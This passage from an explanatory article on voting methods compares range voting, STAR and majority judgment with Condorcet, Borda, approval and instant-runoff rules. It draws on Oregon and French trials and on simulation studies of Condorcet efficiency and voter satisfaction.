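| The majority decides two-candidate races | no | no | yes |
| Raising the winner's score never makes them lose | yes | yes | yes |
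| Sincere voting is never worse than staying at home | yes | no | no |
| A candidate who wins two districts wins them combined | yes | no | no |
| Removing a loser never changes the winner | yes | yes | no |
| Giving one's favourite the top score is always safe | yes | yes | no |
| The result does not depend on equal steps between grades | no | yes | no |

The 13 voters above show two of STAR's failures. The group of 12 elects X, and so would the thirteenth voter alone, but all 13 together elect Y. If only the 12 vote and Z withdraws, Y reaches the final and beats X.

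Majority judgment's distinctive advantage, shown in the last row, is that renumbering the grades in any way that keeps their order leaves the median winner unchanged. A sum counts every half-point equally, although Balinski and Laraki point out that diving and skating judges find it much harder to raise a score from 9 to 9.5 than from 4.5 to 5. With the median, voters still need to agree roughly on what "Good" means, but not on how much better it is than "Fair".

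Both rules also complicate the count. Under majority judgment, a polling station must report how many of each grade a candidate received, not just a total. Under STAR, it must report the totals and a head-to-head count for every pair that might reach the final.

STAR is the better fix for someone who mainly objects that range voting can overrule a majority, because it guarantees majority rule between the finalists and majority judgment does not. Majority judgment suits people who accept grades but distrust adding them up. Utilitarians have little reason to want either rule if voters are sincere, because the candidate with the highest total can lose under both.

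### Where people have used them

Majority judgment has had at least two large trials outside universities and polls, both in France. In 2016 the website LaPrimaire.org used it to choose an independent candidate for the next presidential election, and 32,685 people graded the five finalists. The winner's median was "Excellent". According to Balinski and Laraki, each finalist's grades, listed from highest to lowest, were better than those of everyone ranked below. Range voting would therefore have produced the same order. In January 2022 about 390,000 people used majority judgment in the Primaire populaire, a citizens' vote that chose Christiane Taubira as a left-wing candidate for president.

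STAR dates from 2014, and its supporters have concentrated on Oregon, where voters have rejected it three times. In Lane County in November 2018, 52.4% voted against it. OPB, Oregon's public broadcaster, reported that supporters there had promoted it as a way to end vote-splitting.

Eugene, in the same county, voted in May 2024 on using STAR to elect its mayor and council. The measure lost by 28,818 votes to 15,871, or 64% to 36%, according to Ballotpedia's *Lane County, Oregon ballot measures*. Wilk (2024) reported for the local radio station KLCC that several voter advocacy groups had come out against the measure the month before the vote, arguing that STAR lacked testing and could lead to strategic voting and confusion.

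A statewide proposal failed to reach the ballot that November, as Ballotpedia's *Oregon STAR Voting Initiative (2024)* records. The small city of Oakridge voted on a three-election trial of STAR, but only 46% were in favour.

Political parties have been more willing to use STAR. The Democrats of Multnomah County, which includes most of Portland, adopted it for internal elections in 2019. In 2020 the Independent Party of Oregon used it in its primary, and the state's Democratic Party used it to elect delegates to the national convention. Oregon's Libertarians authorized it for internal elections from 2023. After the defeat in Eugene, Wolk told KLCC that the campaign would help companies and parties adopt STAR so that the public could see how it works in practice.

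## How often does range voting elect the Condorcet winner in models?

The examples so far show that range voting can pass over a Condorcet winner. A rule's Condorcet efficiency is the share of elections with a Condorcet winner in which the rule elects that candidate. If 950 of 1,000 elections have a Condorcet winner and range voting elects that candidate in 760 of them, its efficiency is 80%. The 50 elections without a Condorcet winner don't count. Condorcet methods score 100% by definition.

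Researchers can estimate how often range voting elects the Condorcet winner from real ratings, such as listeners' scores for music, or from elections generated by a mathematical model. In the main models, it does so about 78% to 91% of the time, usually a few percentage points below the Borda count. Whether it does better than approval voting or instant runoff depends on the model's assumptions about voters' opinions.

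### Choosing a spread of opinion

Every model needs a method for generating voters, which Laslier (2010) calls a "culture" in *In Silico Voting Experiments*. In the "impartial culture", each voter independently picks a ranking of the candidates, with every ranking equally likely. In a large electorate, every ranking has nearly the same number of supporters, so every head-to-head contest is almost a tie.

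*Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (Wilson and Pritchard, 2007) uses another common assumption, the "impartial anonymous culture" (IAC), under which every possible tally of how many voters cast each kind of ballot is equally likely. With 100 voters and two kinds of ballot, a 90–10 split is as likely as a 50–50 split. If each voter tossed a coin instead, a 90–10 split would almost never happen. IAC therefore produces more elections with a clear winner than coin tossing does.

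Neither assumption captures the tendency of people who like one conservative candidate to like another. Spatial models do, because they place voters and candidates along one or more dimensions of opinion and assume that voters prefer nearer candidates. With a single dimension, there is always a Condorcet winner, the candidate closest to the median voter. Tideman (2023) reports in *Choosing among the Variety of proposed Voting Reforms* that the rankings in real election data come very close to a spatial model with two or more dimensions and a bell-shaped distribution of voters. In that model, the candidate nearest the centre of the distribution beats all the others head-to-head, so cycles arise only through random error.

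Simulating range voting also requires an assumption about how voters score candidates. In *Probabilistic Models of Profiles for Voting by Evaluation*, Rolland, Aubin and colleagues (2024) criticize most simulation research for generating only rankings. They propose several families of score distributions, which differ in how popular a candidate is and how sharply the candidate divides voters. The choice of distribution can affect how often range voting elects the Condorcet winner even when it doesn't affect the rankings. For example, if a voter's scores for all candidates are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, every ranking is equally likely, whatever the distribution's shape.

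The distribution of scores affects who wins under range voting. Suppose a very large electorate scores two candidates independently at random. If scores fall evenly across the scale, the candidate with the higher total is also the majority's choice about 80% of the time. If half the scores are very close to 0 and the other half very close to 10, the figure drops to 75%. Half the voters then score the two candidates almost equally, so they barely affect the difference between the totals, although each still has a full vote in a head-to-head contest.

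### Three candidates and three scores

El Ouafdi and colleagues calculated exact rates for three candidates and scores of 0, 1 and 2, without random sampling. There are 27 ways to fill in such a ballot, or 24 without the three that give every candidate the same score. They assumed that voters score sincerely and that every possible tally of the 24 kinds of ballot is equally likely.

Five voters can produce 98,280 different tallies, so a computer could check every one and count how often range voting elects the Condorcet winner.

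With a very large electorate, the result depends only on the share of voters who cast each of the 24 possible ballots. The possible combinations of these shares form a 23-dimensional solid. All combinations are equally likely, so the probability of a result is the fraction of the solid's volume where it occurs. A is the Condorcet winner in 32.46% of the solid, and since B and C have the same chances, some candidate is a Condorcet winner in 97.4% of cases. In 28.09% of the solid, A is the Condorcet winner and also has the highest range total, so range voting's Condorcet efficiency is 86.5% (28.09/32.46).

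El Ouafdi and colleagues turned the scores into rankings to compare range voting with rules that use rankings. Tied candidates share the points for the places they occupy, so two candidates tied for first each get half a plurality vote or 1.5 Borda points. For approval voting, a voter who used only two different scores approves every candidate with the higher score. A voter who used all three scores approves the favourite and has a 50% chance of also approving the second choice.

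The table gives the results. Each percentage covers only the cases in which a candidate of that kind exists.

| Rule | Elects the Condorcet winner | Elects the Condorcet loser | Elects the majority favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality with elimination | 97.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Borda | 93.4% | 0% | 99.9997% |
| Approval voting | 91.5% | 0.11% | 99.996% |
| Range voting (0, 1, 2) | 86.5% | 0.98% | 99.991% |
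| Plurality | 84.9% | 2.2% | 100% |
| Negative plurality | 78.2% | 2.2% | 95.5% |

Under negative plurality, each voter votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest such votes wins. With three candidates, plurality with elimination is the same as instant runoff.

The figure for plurality with elimination follows from the one for negative plurality. Plurality with elimination fails to elect a Condorcet winner only when that candidate has the fewest first choices. Reversing every voter's ranking turns that candidate into a Condorcet loser with the fewest last places, whom negative plurality would elect. Plurality with elimination therefore misses a Condorcet winner as often as negative plurality elects a Condorcet loser, which is 2.2% of the time.

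In El Ouafdi and colleagues' model, range voting passes over a majority favourite in only about one case in 11,000, and they conclude that this failure as such is no cause for concern. But the model produces a majority favourite in only 0.39% of cases, because each candidate is the sole favourite on just five of the 24 possible ballots, or for about 21% of voters on average. When there is a majority favourite, the remaining voters are usually spread over many different ballots instead of united behind one rival, which leaves the favourite well ahead on points.

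Many real elections have a majority favourite, and the opposition often unites behind one rival. The failure also requires the favourite's own supporters to rate that rival fairly highly, as in the five-voter example. The one-in-11,000 figure is weak evidence of how often these conditions occur together in politics. The same reservation applies, less strongly, to the 1% risk of electing a Condorcet loser.

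### Why approval voting comes out ahead

Approval voting does better than range voting with three scores, even though its voters can express less. This is partly because 18 of the 24 ballots use only two different scores. Voters with these ballots can express their whole ranking by approving the higher-scored group. If everyone voted like this, approval totals would match every head-to-head result, and the Condorcet winner would always win. Range voting doesn't have this guarantee, because a ballot of 2, 0, 0 counts for twice as much as one of 1, 0, 0.

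El Ouafdi and colleagues tested how far this matters by fixing the share of voters who use all three scores and so rank the candidates without ties:

| Voters who rank all three strictly | Range voting | Approval voting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 100% |
| One quarter | 86.4% | 91.0% |
| One third | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| One half | 89.4% | 89.0% |
| Two thirds | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| Three quarters | 90.9% | 90.6% |
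| All | 91.1% | 91.1% |

Approval voting's lead disappears once half the voters rank the candidates strictly. In the main calculation, an average of one quarter do so, because six of the 24 possible ballots are strict rankings and every ballot has the same average share of the vote. No evidence about real voters supports the one-quarter figure.

Range voting on this three-step scale has the same 91.1% result as the Borda count because a voter who ranks three candidates strictly must score them 2, 1 and 0, which is a Borda ballot. Approval voting gives scores in the same proportions on average if half of these voters approve their second choice. On a longer scale, range totals need not match the Borda count, so the 91.1% figure for range voting applies only to three steps.

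Approval voting also benefits from the assumption about second choices. Its efficiency in the main calculation falls from 91.5% to 87.1%, barely above range voting's 86.5%, if voters with a strict ranking approve only their favourite.

Range voting's five-point deficit against approval voting in this model comes entirely from voters who leave one end of the scale unused, as half of the 24 ballots do. Under approval voting, a strict ranking gives the three candidates 1, ½ and 0 points on average, and any other ballot gives 1 to the higher group and 0 to the lower. Doubling these numbers produces 2, 1, 0 and 2 or 0, the same scores voters would give under range voting if they all used the whole scale. Range voting would then also elect the Condorcet winner in 91.5% of cases, and its risk of electing a Condorcet loser would fall from 0.98% to 0.11%.

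That is probably too many. In the French experiment of 2017, most voters on the 0 to 3 scale used both ends, though they had eleven candidates to score. But when at least half the voters rank strictly, rescaling lowers range voting's efficiency by less than half a point.

All these differences also depend on sincere voting, since range voting works like approval voting when voters use only the top and bottom scores.

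In an earlier study, *Le système de vote par note à trois niveaux*, Smaoui and Lepelley (2013) examined range voting with three scores against the standard conditions of voting theory, and regarded its failures with Condorcet winners and losers as its main flaw. El Ouafdi and colleagues report that the simulations in that study, which used a completely different model of opinion, ranked the same five one-stage rules in the same order by Condorcet efficiency, except that range voting came ahead of approval voting. Smaoui and Lepelley co-wrote both studies, so the reversal can't come from rival camps each choosing a convenient model. It suggests that neither order of the two rules holds in general.

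### Simulations with voters and candidates in space

Spatial models give range voting a clearer advantage over approval voting. The best-known early results come from *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (Merrill, 1984), which estimated how often seven rules elect the Condorcet winner in a "random society" and in a spatial model. Range voting was not one of the rules, but Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* reprints tables of Merrill's results that include a row for the "utility maximizer", the candidate with the highest average utility. Range voting would elect that candidate if voters reported their utilities sincerely, in a common unit and without rescaling.

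The reprinted results are for five candidates. The ranges in the table cover four versions of the spatial model, with two or four issues and with or without correlation between a voter's positions on different issues.

| Rule | Random society | Candidates as spread out as voters | Candidates half as spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximizer (stands in for range voting) | 78% | 83–90% | 80–86% |
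| Borda | 85% | 86–92% | 84–88% |
| Approval voting | 67% | 74–84% | 73–82% |
| Instant runoff | 88% | 78–97% | 34–72% |
| Plurality | 60% | 57–81% | 21–42% |

In all nine settings, the utility maximizer is the Condorcet winner more often than the approval winner is, and less often than the Borda winner is. It trails the Borda winner by only one to four points in the spatial model. It leads the approval winner by four to eleven points.

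With very many voters in a symmetrical cloud, the candidate nearest the centre should be both the utility maximizer and the Condorcet winner, as Pivato's result for spatial models implies. Some of the misses in the table must therefore come from the limited number of voters in each simulation, because a small sample never forms a perfectly symmetrical cloud. In a national electorate of this kind, unrescaled range voting would elect the Condorcet winner more often than these figures show, but it might not if voters rescaled.

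Instant runoff is far more sensitive to where the candidates stand. When they crowd towards the centre, rivals on either side take first choices from the Condorcet winner, who may be eliminated early. John Chamberlin and Michael Cohen found the same pattern in 1978 with four candidates, four issues and 1,000 voters. Accurate Democracy reports that instant runoff's Condorcet efficiency was 84% when the candidates were widely spread and 32% when they were close together, compared with 97% and 85% for Borda. In an impartial culture, where candidates have no positions, instant runoff reached 92%, three percentage points above Borda.

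*A statistical model for Condorcet efficiency based on simulation* (Merrill, 1985) fitted a logistic regression to simulated elections. The regression estimates the Condorcet efficiency of six rules from the number of candidates and issues, the correlation between issues, and the spread of the candidates relative to the voters.

Whether range voting or instant runoff elects the Condorcet winner more often depends on the model. Instant runoff is 11 percentage points ahead in the exact calculation for three candidates, but 14 to 46 points behind in Merrill's simulations with crowded candidates. Actual elections look more like the first result. Tideman counts 177 U.S. municipal instant-runoff elections with more than two candidates, and the Condorcet winner won 176 of them.

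That record doesn't disprove the crowded model, because some city races have only one or two serious candidates, and nearly any rule will elect the Condorcet winner in those. Tideman worries that in elections to Congress, where a single left–right line matters more, candidates on both sides would move close enough to the centre to squeeze out centrists. Begich's elimination in Alaska in August 2022 shows that a Condorcet winner can lose this way.

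### More candidates

With more candidates, a Condorcet winner is less likely to exist, and plurality is less likely to elect one that does. *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections* (2021) extends the exact method to more candidates. When voters rank the candidates strictly and every tally is equally likely, a Condorcet winner exists in 93.8% of cases with three candidates, 83.8% with four and 75.3% with five. When one exists, plurality elects it 88.1% of the time with three candidates, 74.3% with four and 61.4% with five. The paper conjectures that all the probabilities it tracks keep falling as the number of candidates grows.

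The same paper calculates an efficiency of 78.6% for approval voting with five candidates. That is 13 points below the figure El Ouafdi and colleagues found with three, but the comparison is rough because the two calculations start from different sets of ballots. An equivalent calculation for range voting would be much larger. A ballot with five candidates has 240 useful forms on a scale of 0, 1, 2, ten times as many as with three candidates, and more than 160,000 on a scale of 0 to 10.

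Simulation can handle larger fields of candidates more easily. Mukherjee (2026), in *Electoral Systems Simulator*, tested range voting with five to eight candidates on a map with an economic and a social dimension. Each voter gave the nearest candidate the maximum score, and scores fell linearly with distance. The eight electorates, with 5,000 or 6,000 voters each, represent different kinds of politics, from consensual to sharply divided.

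Range voting, Borda and the Schulze method produced the same outcome in three of the eight electorates: a consensual one with seven candidates, a lopsided one with six, and one with six candidates and a dominant party. Schulze is a Condorcet method, so range voting also elected the Condorcet winner wherever these three electorates had one. The order of the rules stayed the same when Mukherjee redrew 2,000 voters 200 times for each electorate, so the agreement did not depend on a single draw.

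But a Condorcet efficiency can't be calculated from three matches. Mukherjee designed the electorates by hand and fixed the candidates' positions, so the 200 redraws change only the voters. Also, the study's main measure is the winner's distance from the centre of opinion, not the share of Condorcet winners elected.

In a much larger study for the research organisation Mathematica, *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, Zhang, Killewald and colleagues (2025) simulated more than half a million US Senate elections. To make the voters more realistic, they based their model on the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys. They varied the number of candidates, the type of primary, polarization, the strength of party loyalty and the number of voters who left their rankings incomplete.

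One study compared eight rules on how well they resisted spoilers and how often they elected centrist, representative and majority-preferred winners. Condorcet methods did consistently better than the other rules and differed little from one another. Plurality and instant runoff came last on every measure. Only Copeland was completely immune to the kind of spoiler effect the study tested.

These results bear on range voting only indirectly, because the published summary identifies plurality, instant runoff and Copeland but not the other five rules. We therefore can't tell from it which side of the gap range voting or approval voting falls on. The results do add to the evidence that instant runoff can perform badly in models that draw on real voters' opinions, which one would not expect from the exact calculation for three candidates. Part of the gap follows from the study's design, because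 one of its measures is how often a rule elects majority-preferred winners. The simulated voters and candidates did not act strategically, and Zhang and colleagues say a more realistic model should include both kinds of strategy.

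## Does range voting leave voters better off in simulations?

Utilitarians care less about electing the Condorcet winner than about how well the winner suits the voters as a whole. Nobody can measure that in a real election, because ballots don't show how much each voter would gain from each result. In a simulation, researchers invent the voters, so they know which candidate would be best for them.

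Range voting comes first in most of these simulations when voters are honest. Its lead over Condorcet methods is large in some models and disappears in others, depending mainly on how the model generates opinions and whether voters rescale their scores.

### From utilities to regret

A typical simulation works like this:

1. The computer gives each voter a utility for each candidate.
2. It turns the utilities into ballots. An honest plurality voter picks the candidate with the highest utility, for example, while an honest range voter may rescale the utilities to fill the scale.
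3. It counts the ballots under each rule.
4. It adds up all the voters' utilities for each candidate and subtracts the winner's total from the highest total. The difference is the "regret" for that election.
5. It repeats the process with new voters, often millions of times, and averages the results.

This average is the rule's Bayesian regret, and lower is better. If the scores in the five-voter example are utilities, the totals are 44 for B, 30 for A and 10 for C. Range voting elects B, with a regret of 0. Plurality elects A, with a regret of 14. A winner drawn at random would have an average total of 28, so the average regret would be 16.

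Regret is hard to compare across studies because it depends on the number of voters and the units of utility. Voter satisfaction efficiency removes this problem. If U is the average utility of the rule's winners, O that of the best candidates and R that of candidates picked at random, it equals

(U − R) ÷ (O − R).

In the five-voter example, electing A gives (30 − 28) ÷ (44 − 28), or 12.5%. Electing C gives −112.5%, because C is worse than a random winner. Studies average the utilities over all their elections before dividing. The Center for Election Science, an American organisation that promotes approval voting, gives an equivalent formula: 1 − (the rule's regret ÷ the regret of a random winner).

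The centre also notes that the measure doesn't show how a rule affects who runs for office or how they campaign. It adds that the measure relies on voters' opinions of the candidates, which may be a poor guide to how much voters will benefit from what the winner does in office.

### Smith's simulations

The best-known results come from Smith's 2000 study. It used two to five candidates, 5 to 200 voters, and six ways of generating utilities, for a total of 144 settings. In the simplest model, every utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In others, voters and candidates have random positions on one to four issues, and a voter's utility from a candidate rises with their agreement and includes a random amount. Each regret figure averages at least 666,666 elections.

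The table shows results for five candidates, 20 voters and random utilities. Shentrup converted Smith's regrets into percentages in *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*. The Condorcet method in the table resolves cycles by electing the candidate whose defeats have the smallest total margin.

| Rule | Regret, honest | Satisfaction, honest | Regret, strategic | Satisfaction, strategic |
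|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 0.049 | 96.7% | 0.316 | 79.0% |
| Borda | 0.131 | 91.3% | 0.702 | 53.3% |
| Approval voting | 0.206 | 86.3% | 0.316 | 79.0% |
| Condorcet method | 0.222 | 85.2% | 0.863 | 42.6% |
| Instant runoff | 0.323 | 78.5% | 0.915 | 39.1% |
| Plurality | 0.486 | 67.6% | 0.915 | 39.1% |
| Random winner | 1.502 | 0% | 1.502 | 0% |

The regrets are totals for all 20 voters, so the average regret per voter is about 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1 under honest range voting, compared with 0.075 for a random winner. Range and approval voting have the same strategic figures because strategic range voters use only the top and bottom scores.

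Range voting had the lowest regret in all 144 settings, whether voters were all honest or all strategic. For instance, with 50 voters and two issues, honest range voting reached 94.7%, compared with 90.0% for Borda and 85.4% for the Condorcet method.

Other work supports Smith's arithmetic. The open-source program *Election Simulator 3000*, available on PyPI, reproduces a table Robert Weber published in the 1970s from a similar random-utility model. For three candidates, Weber's table gives Borda 86.5% and plurality 75.1%. Smith's regrets for 20 voters convert to 86.6% and 76.1%.

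Shentrup concludes that range voting doubles the benefit of inventing democracy. With strategic voters, plurality scores about 39 points more than a random winner, and range voting scores about 40 more than plurality. This comparison treats random selection as equivalent to rule without elections. The advocates' page *Why range voting is "uniquely best" among all common proposals* defends this by assuming that monarchs were, on average, at least as good as a random candidate. But the simulation doesn't include monarchs, and its random winner is still one of the candidates. The simulation also leaves out voters' power to remove a bad ruler at the next election.

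### Is the test circular?

The obvious objection is that the test's design guarantees that range voting wins. If the best candidate is the one with the highest total utility, and voters write their exact utilities on their ballots, range voting must elect the best candidate every time. Smith's program includes this ideal case as a baseline, with zero regret by definition.

The 0.049 for honest range voting comes entirely from a different assumption, that Smith's honest voters rescale their utilities to fill the scale. A voter with utilities from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore gets as much influence as one with utilities from 0 to 1. The voters make no other errors, because they know their own utilities and can write any number on the scale.

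The results for two candidates confirm this. With only two candidates, rescaling turns range voting into a majority vote, and with 20 voters and random utilities, range voting, Borda, plurality and instant runoff all have the same regret of 0.142. Range voting's satisfaction score is 80.5% with two candidates, 91.5% with three, 95.0% with four and 96.7% with five. With more candidates, each voter's best and worst randomly drawn utilities tend to lie closer to 1 and 0, so rescaling has less effect. Plurality's score falls from 80.5% to 67.6% over the same range.

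Rounding the ratings seems to make little difference. Smith didn't test it, but Olson's *Simulation Of Various Voting Models for Close Elections* compared unrounded ratings with a scale from 1 to 10 in a separate 2003 simulation. The results were often identical and always very close. Wolk and colleagues report that earlier simulations favoured a 0 to 5 scale over shorter ones, and that lengthening the scale further helped less and less.

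Voters' ignorance lowered satisfaction far more than a poor voting rule did in Smith's simulations. Smith added random errors to voters' utilities before they voted, then judged the winner by the true utilities. In one test, with 200 voters, four candidates and random utilities, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.99, more than three times that of the utilities. Range voting's satisfaction score fell from 95% to 26%, and plurality's from 70% to 20%. Range voting remained the best rule at each level of ignorance Smith tried, but its lead over plurality shrank from 25 points to 6.

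Olson also found that rated ballots gave the highest average satisfaction, although Condorcet results worsened least as errors grew. Both simulations use random errors, which tend to cancel out, so neither covers a misleading campaign that shifts everyone's opinion of a candidate in the same direction.

The test is therefore useful for measuring how much each practical problem reduces welfare, but someone who rejects adding utilities has no reason to find it persuasive. Smith makes a similar complaint about Condorcet efficiency, calling it a measure "intentionally contrived" to make Condorcet's system the best possible. Each measure favors the rules that share its definition of the best candidate.

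### Frontrunners picked at random

Smith's strategic voters know which two candidates lead the polls. Under plurality, they vote for whichever of those two they prefer. Under instant runoff and the Condorcet method, they rank that candidate first and the other frontrunner last. Under range voting, they give the frontrunner they prefer the maximum score and the other the minimum. They also give the maximum to any other candidate they like better than the average of the candidates polling ahead of it.

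But the simulated polls contain no information. The program always treats candidates 1 and 2 as the frontrunners, regardless of how much the voters like them. With five candidates, the best one is a frontrunner only 40% of the time.

Strategic voting makes most rules perform much worse. Smith proves that, in large electorates without ties, strategic voters under plurality, instant runoff and several Condorcet methods always elect the more popular of the two frontrunners. In the simulations, plurality and instant runoff with strategic voters have a regret of 0.915, the same as a rule that picks two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them.

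Range voting does better because voters can give a third candidate the maximum score without lowering their score for the frontrunner they prefer. This is a real advantage if polls, money or the media promote poor candidates, but if polls usually identify good candidates, Smith's figures overstate how much strategic voting harms the other rules.

In the online discussion *Simplified VSE graph* (Quinn and Smith, 2017), Smith defended the arbitrary frontrunners but allowed that they might be "an exaggeration of the problem". Smith's example was Donald Trump, who became a frontrunner in 2016 by winning a plurality primary, not because an honest poll had found him to be the best candidate.

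### When Condorcet methods do better

Smith later replaced some of the simulations with mathematical proofs. In one model, every voter's utility for every candidate is an independent draw from the same bell-shaped distribution. Smith (2008), in *The Best Rank-Order Voting System versus Range Voting*, found that with three candidates and a very large electorate, range voting has less regret than any rule that uses rankings. This holds for honest voters, strategic voters and any mixture of the two. Smith later extended the result to up to nine candidates.

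Even in this model, Smith found another way of using rating ballots that does slightly better than range voting if more than about 91% of voters are honest. Smith still recommends range voting, partly because the other rule works like plurality when voters are strategic.

Like the impartial culture, this model and Smith's earlier ones give no candidate a built-in advantage. With five candidates, a million voters and random utilities between 0 and 1, the best candidate would typically be only about 0.0003 per voter better than the average one. Voter satisfaction efficiency does not show how small this difference is, because it measures the share of the available gain that a rule achieves. Smith concedes that the simulated elections are close by design but replies that small electorates still produce large majorities by chance.

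In most spatial models, by contrast, a candidate near the centre really is better for the electorate as a whole. Smith (2008), in *Best voting systems in D-dimensional politics models*, turned to models of this kind and found one in which Condorcet methods beat range voting. The result depends on these assumptions, which *Range Voting and Best Voting Systems* summarizes:

- Voters form a bell-shaped cloud that looks the same in every direction from its centre.
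- A voter's utility for a candidate depends on the straight-line distance between them.
- The electorate is extremely large.

Under these conditions, the candidate nearest the centre is both the best candidate and the Condorcet winner, so range voting can do worse than a Condorcet method only because voters rescale.

For example, three voters stand at −4, 0 and 4 on a line, and candidates X, Y and Z stand at 0, 2 and 10. Each voter rescales their scores so that the nearest candidate gets 10 and the farthest gets 0.

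| Voter's position | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 26 | 0 |

X is at the centre, has the smallest total distance from the voters and beats both rivals head-to-head, but Y wins. Each voter's distances to X and Y differ by two units. Those two units make up only a fifth of the scale for the voters at −4 and 0, because Z is so far from them, but half of the scale for the voter at 4, who is closer to Z. Y would also win in a very large bell-shaped electorate centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 4.

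Smith also studied a model in which every issue is a yes-or-no question. Honest range voting is always optimal in this model, even if some issues matter more than others, while Condorcet methods can fail. Smith warns that both results seem to depend sensitively on the model's exact definition, unlike the results for independent random utilities.

### Why Darlington still prefers minimax

Range voting can also perform best in a spatial model if voters do not rescale their scores. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, simulated 100,000 elections, each with 10 candidates and 100 voters in a two-dimensional, bell-shaped distribution. A voter's score for a candidate was 10 minus the distance between them. Darlington compared 13 rules by how close their winners were to the voters' average position.

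Range voting ranked first and minimax second, followed by several other Condorcet methods. Approval voting, instant runoff, the two-round system and plurality took the last four places. Range voting did better than minimax in 6,835 simulated elections and worse in 2,433, and the two did equally well in the other 91%.

Darlington measures how close the winner is to the centre, not total utility. Minimax could never have beaten range voting on total utility, because these voters wrote their exact utilities on their ballots. Minimax beat range voting in 2,433 elections because the candidate nearest the voters' average position doesn't always have the smallest average distance from the voters.

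Darlington thinks range voting's victory has little practical importance, partly because real voters, unlike the simulated ones, don't know exactly how far they are from each candidate. The stronger reason is that a few voters can overturn a clear lead by exaggerating their ratings, as in Darlington's 99-voter example.

Minimax is also open to strategic voting. Suppose B's supporters fear that A will beat everyone head-to-head. They can rank A below C, a candidate they like even less, to make C beat A. If this creates a cycle in which B has the narrowest defeat, B wins. Darlington found that this tactic could succeed in a "very noticeable fraction" of simulated elections if enough voters joined in.

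But the plotters must predict the margins between all three candidates, and a mistake can elect C. If A's supporters try the same trick against B, C may beat both. A public campaign would also need many participants, so opponents would probably hear of it and respond. Darlington thinks these risks would deter most plots and proposes that society try minimax as an experiment. The simulation does not test whether the risks would deter plotters.

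### Welfare against resistance to strategy

In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (2015), Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman measured both qualities in the same elections. They tested 54 rules on three-candidate elections generated from two sets of opinion surveys and four mathematical models. Their largest source was the Politbarometer, a German survey that asks people to rate politicians. They constructed 126,637 elections from 610 of these surveys, conducted between 1977 and 2008.

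These simulations measured how often each rule elected the candidate with the highest total rating when everyone voted sincerely. They also measured how often the sincere result was safe from strategy, meaning that no group of voters could get a winner they all preferred by changing their ballots while everyone else voted sincerely. Condorcet-Hare, one of the rules tested, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the instant-runoff winner otherwise.

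| Rule | Elects the highest-rated candidate | Safe from strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting, original ratings | 100% | 18.1% |
| Range voting, rescaled ratings | 95.5% | 70.3% |
| Borda | 95.4% | 62.3% |
| Approval voting | 95.4% | 71.9% |
| Minimax | 95.2% | 84.6% |
| Condorcet-Hare | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| Instant runoff | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| Plurality | 90.3% | 77.5% |

The 100% figure is again circular, because the same ratings serve as both ballots and utilities. Once voters rescale their ratings, range voting beats minimax by only 0.3 percentage points. Rescaling also makes range voting much harder to manipulate, because voters who already use the whole scale have less room to exaggerate.

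All but one of these rules are within a few points of one another on welfare, whereas Smith found wide gaps. One reason is that real politicians differ in popularity. If one of three politicians is clearly more popular than the others, almost any rule will elect that politician. Smith's candidates are evenly matched, so the choice of rule matters more often.

Green-Armytage and colleagues conclude that Condorcet-Hare best combines welfare and resistance to strategy. Rescaled range voting scores about a third of a percentage point higher on welfare but 28 points lower on resistance to strategy. They think range voting might be the best choice where people can trust one another to be honest, such as among friends choosing a restaurant.

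This measure of resistance to strategic voting is strict, though. An election counts as unsafe even if a strategy would succeed only when thousands of voters coordinated perfectly and their opponents did nothing. The measure therefore shows how often opportunities for strategic voting exist, not how often voters would find and use them. Two rules that do equally well on it could still face different amounts of strategic voting in practice, because exaggerating scores is simple, while ranking a strong rival below a disliked candidate is risky.

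### What better polls change

Wolk and colleagues gave their voters more useful polls than Smith did. Before each election, their model runs an approval poll and adds random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Strategic voters use the results to judge each candidate's chances. The model also places people with similar views in clusters, which allows more cycles than a single bell-shaped distribution.

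Across 10,000 simulated electorates, each with six candidates and 5,001 voters, STAR (a score count followed by a majority runoff) and a version of minimax gave the highest voter satisfaction of the rules tested. Approval voting also did well when voters behaved in the way that suited it best.

Strategic voting often helped the electorate as a whole. Under every rule that rewarded voters for using the polls, satisfaction was higher when they used them. Smith found the opposite for plurality, whose score fell from 67.6% to 39.1% when voters became strategic. An informative poll helps voters unite behind a good candidate with a real chance, while Smith's arbitrary polls lead them to two random candidates.

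The two studies also differ on strategy under Condorcet methods. Smith's strategic voters all rank one frontrunner last, whether or not this helps them. Wolk and colleagues found that the strategies they tested under minimax hurt the voters who used them, on average. Neither Smith nor Wolk and colleagues looked for the best strategy under a Condorcet method, so a better one might still help the voters who use it.

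Wolk and colleagues did not specify a strategy for plain range voting, so the evidence on it is indirect. Their approval voting results show roughly what to expect if range voters use only the top and bottom scores. STAR's good results do not carry over to range voting, because STAR's runoff gives voters a reason to give their favourites different scores.

Wolk heads the Equal Vote Coalition, which gives readers a reason for caution. Quinn joined its board in 2020, according to the coalition's *Election Accuracy*. But minimax did as well as STAR in their results, and the broad pattern held when they changed the opinion model, the number of candidates and the accuracy of the polls. Their code is public.

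### Which conclusions survive a change of model?

The most robust result is that plurality performs poorly. It had the lowest satisfaction score of the common rules in Smith's tables when voters were honest, came last of 13 rules in Darlington's study, and was several points behind the other rules in the German surveys. It also did poorly in Olson's random electorates.

Range voting's lead over approval voting among honest voters varies more. It was about 10 percentage points in Smith's five-candidate elections but only 0.1 in the German data with rescaled ratings. The lead disappears if everyone uses only the top and bottom scores.

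Whether approval voting or a Condorcet method does better depends on how the elections are simulated. In Smith's random-utility elections, honest approval voting is slightly ahead, by 86.3% to 85.2%, but with two issues the Condorcet method leads by 85.4% to 83.5%.

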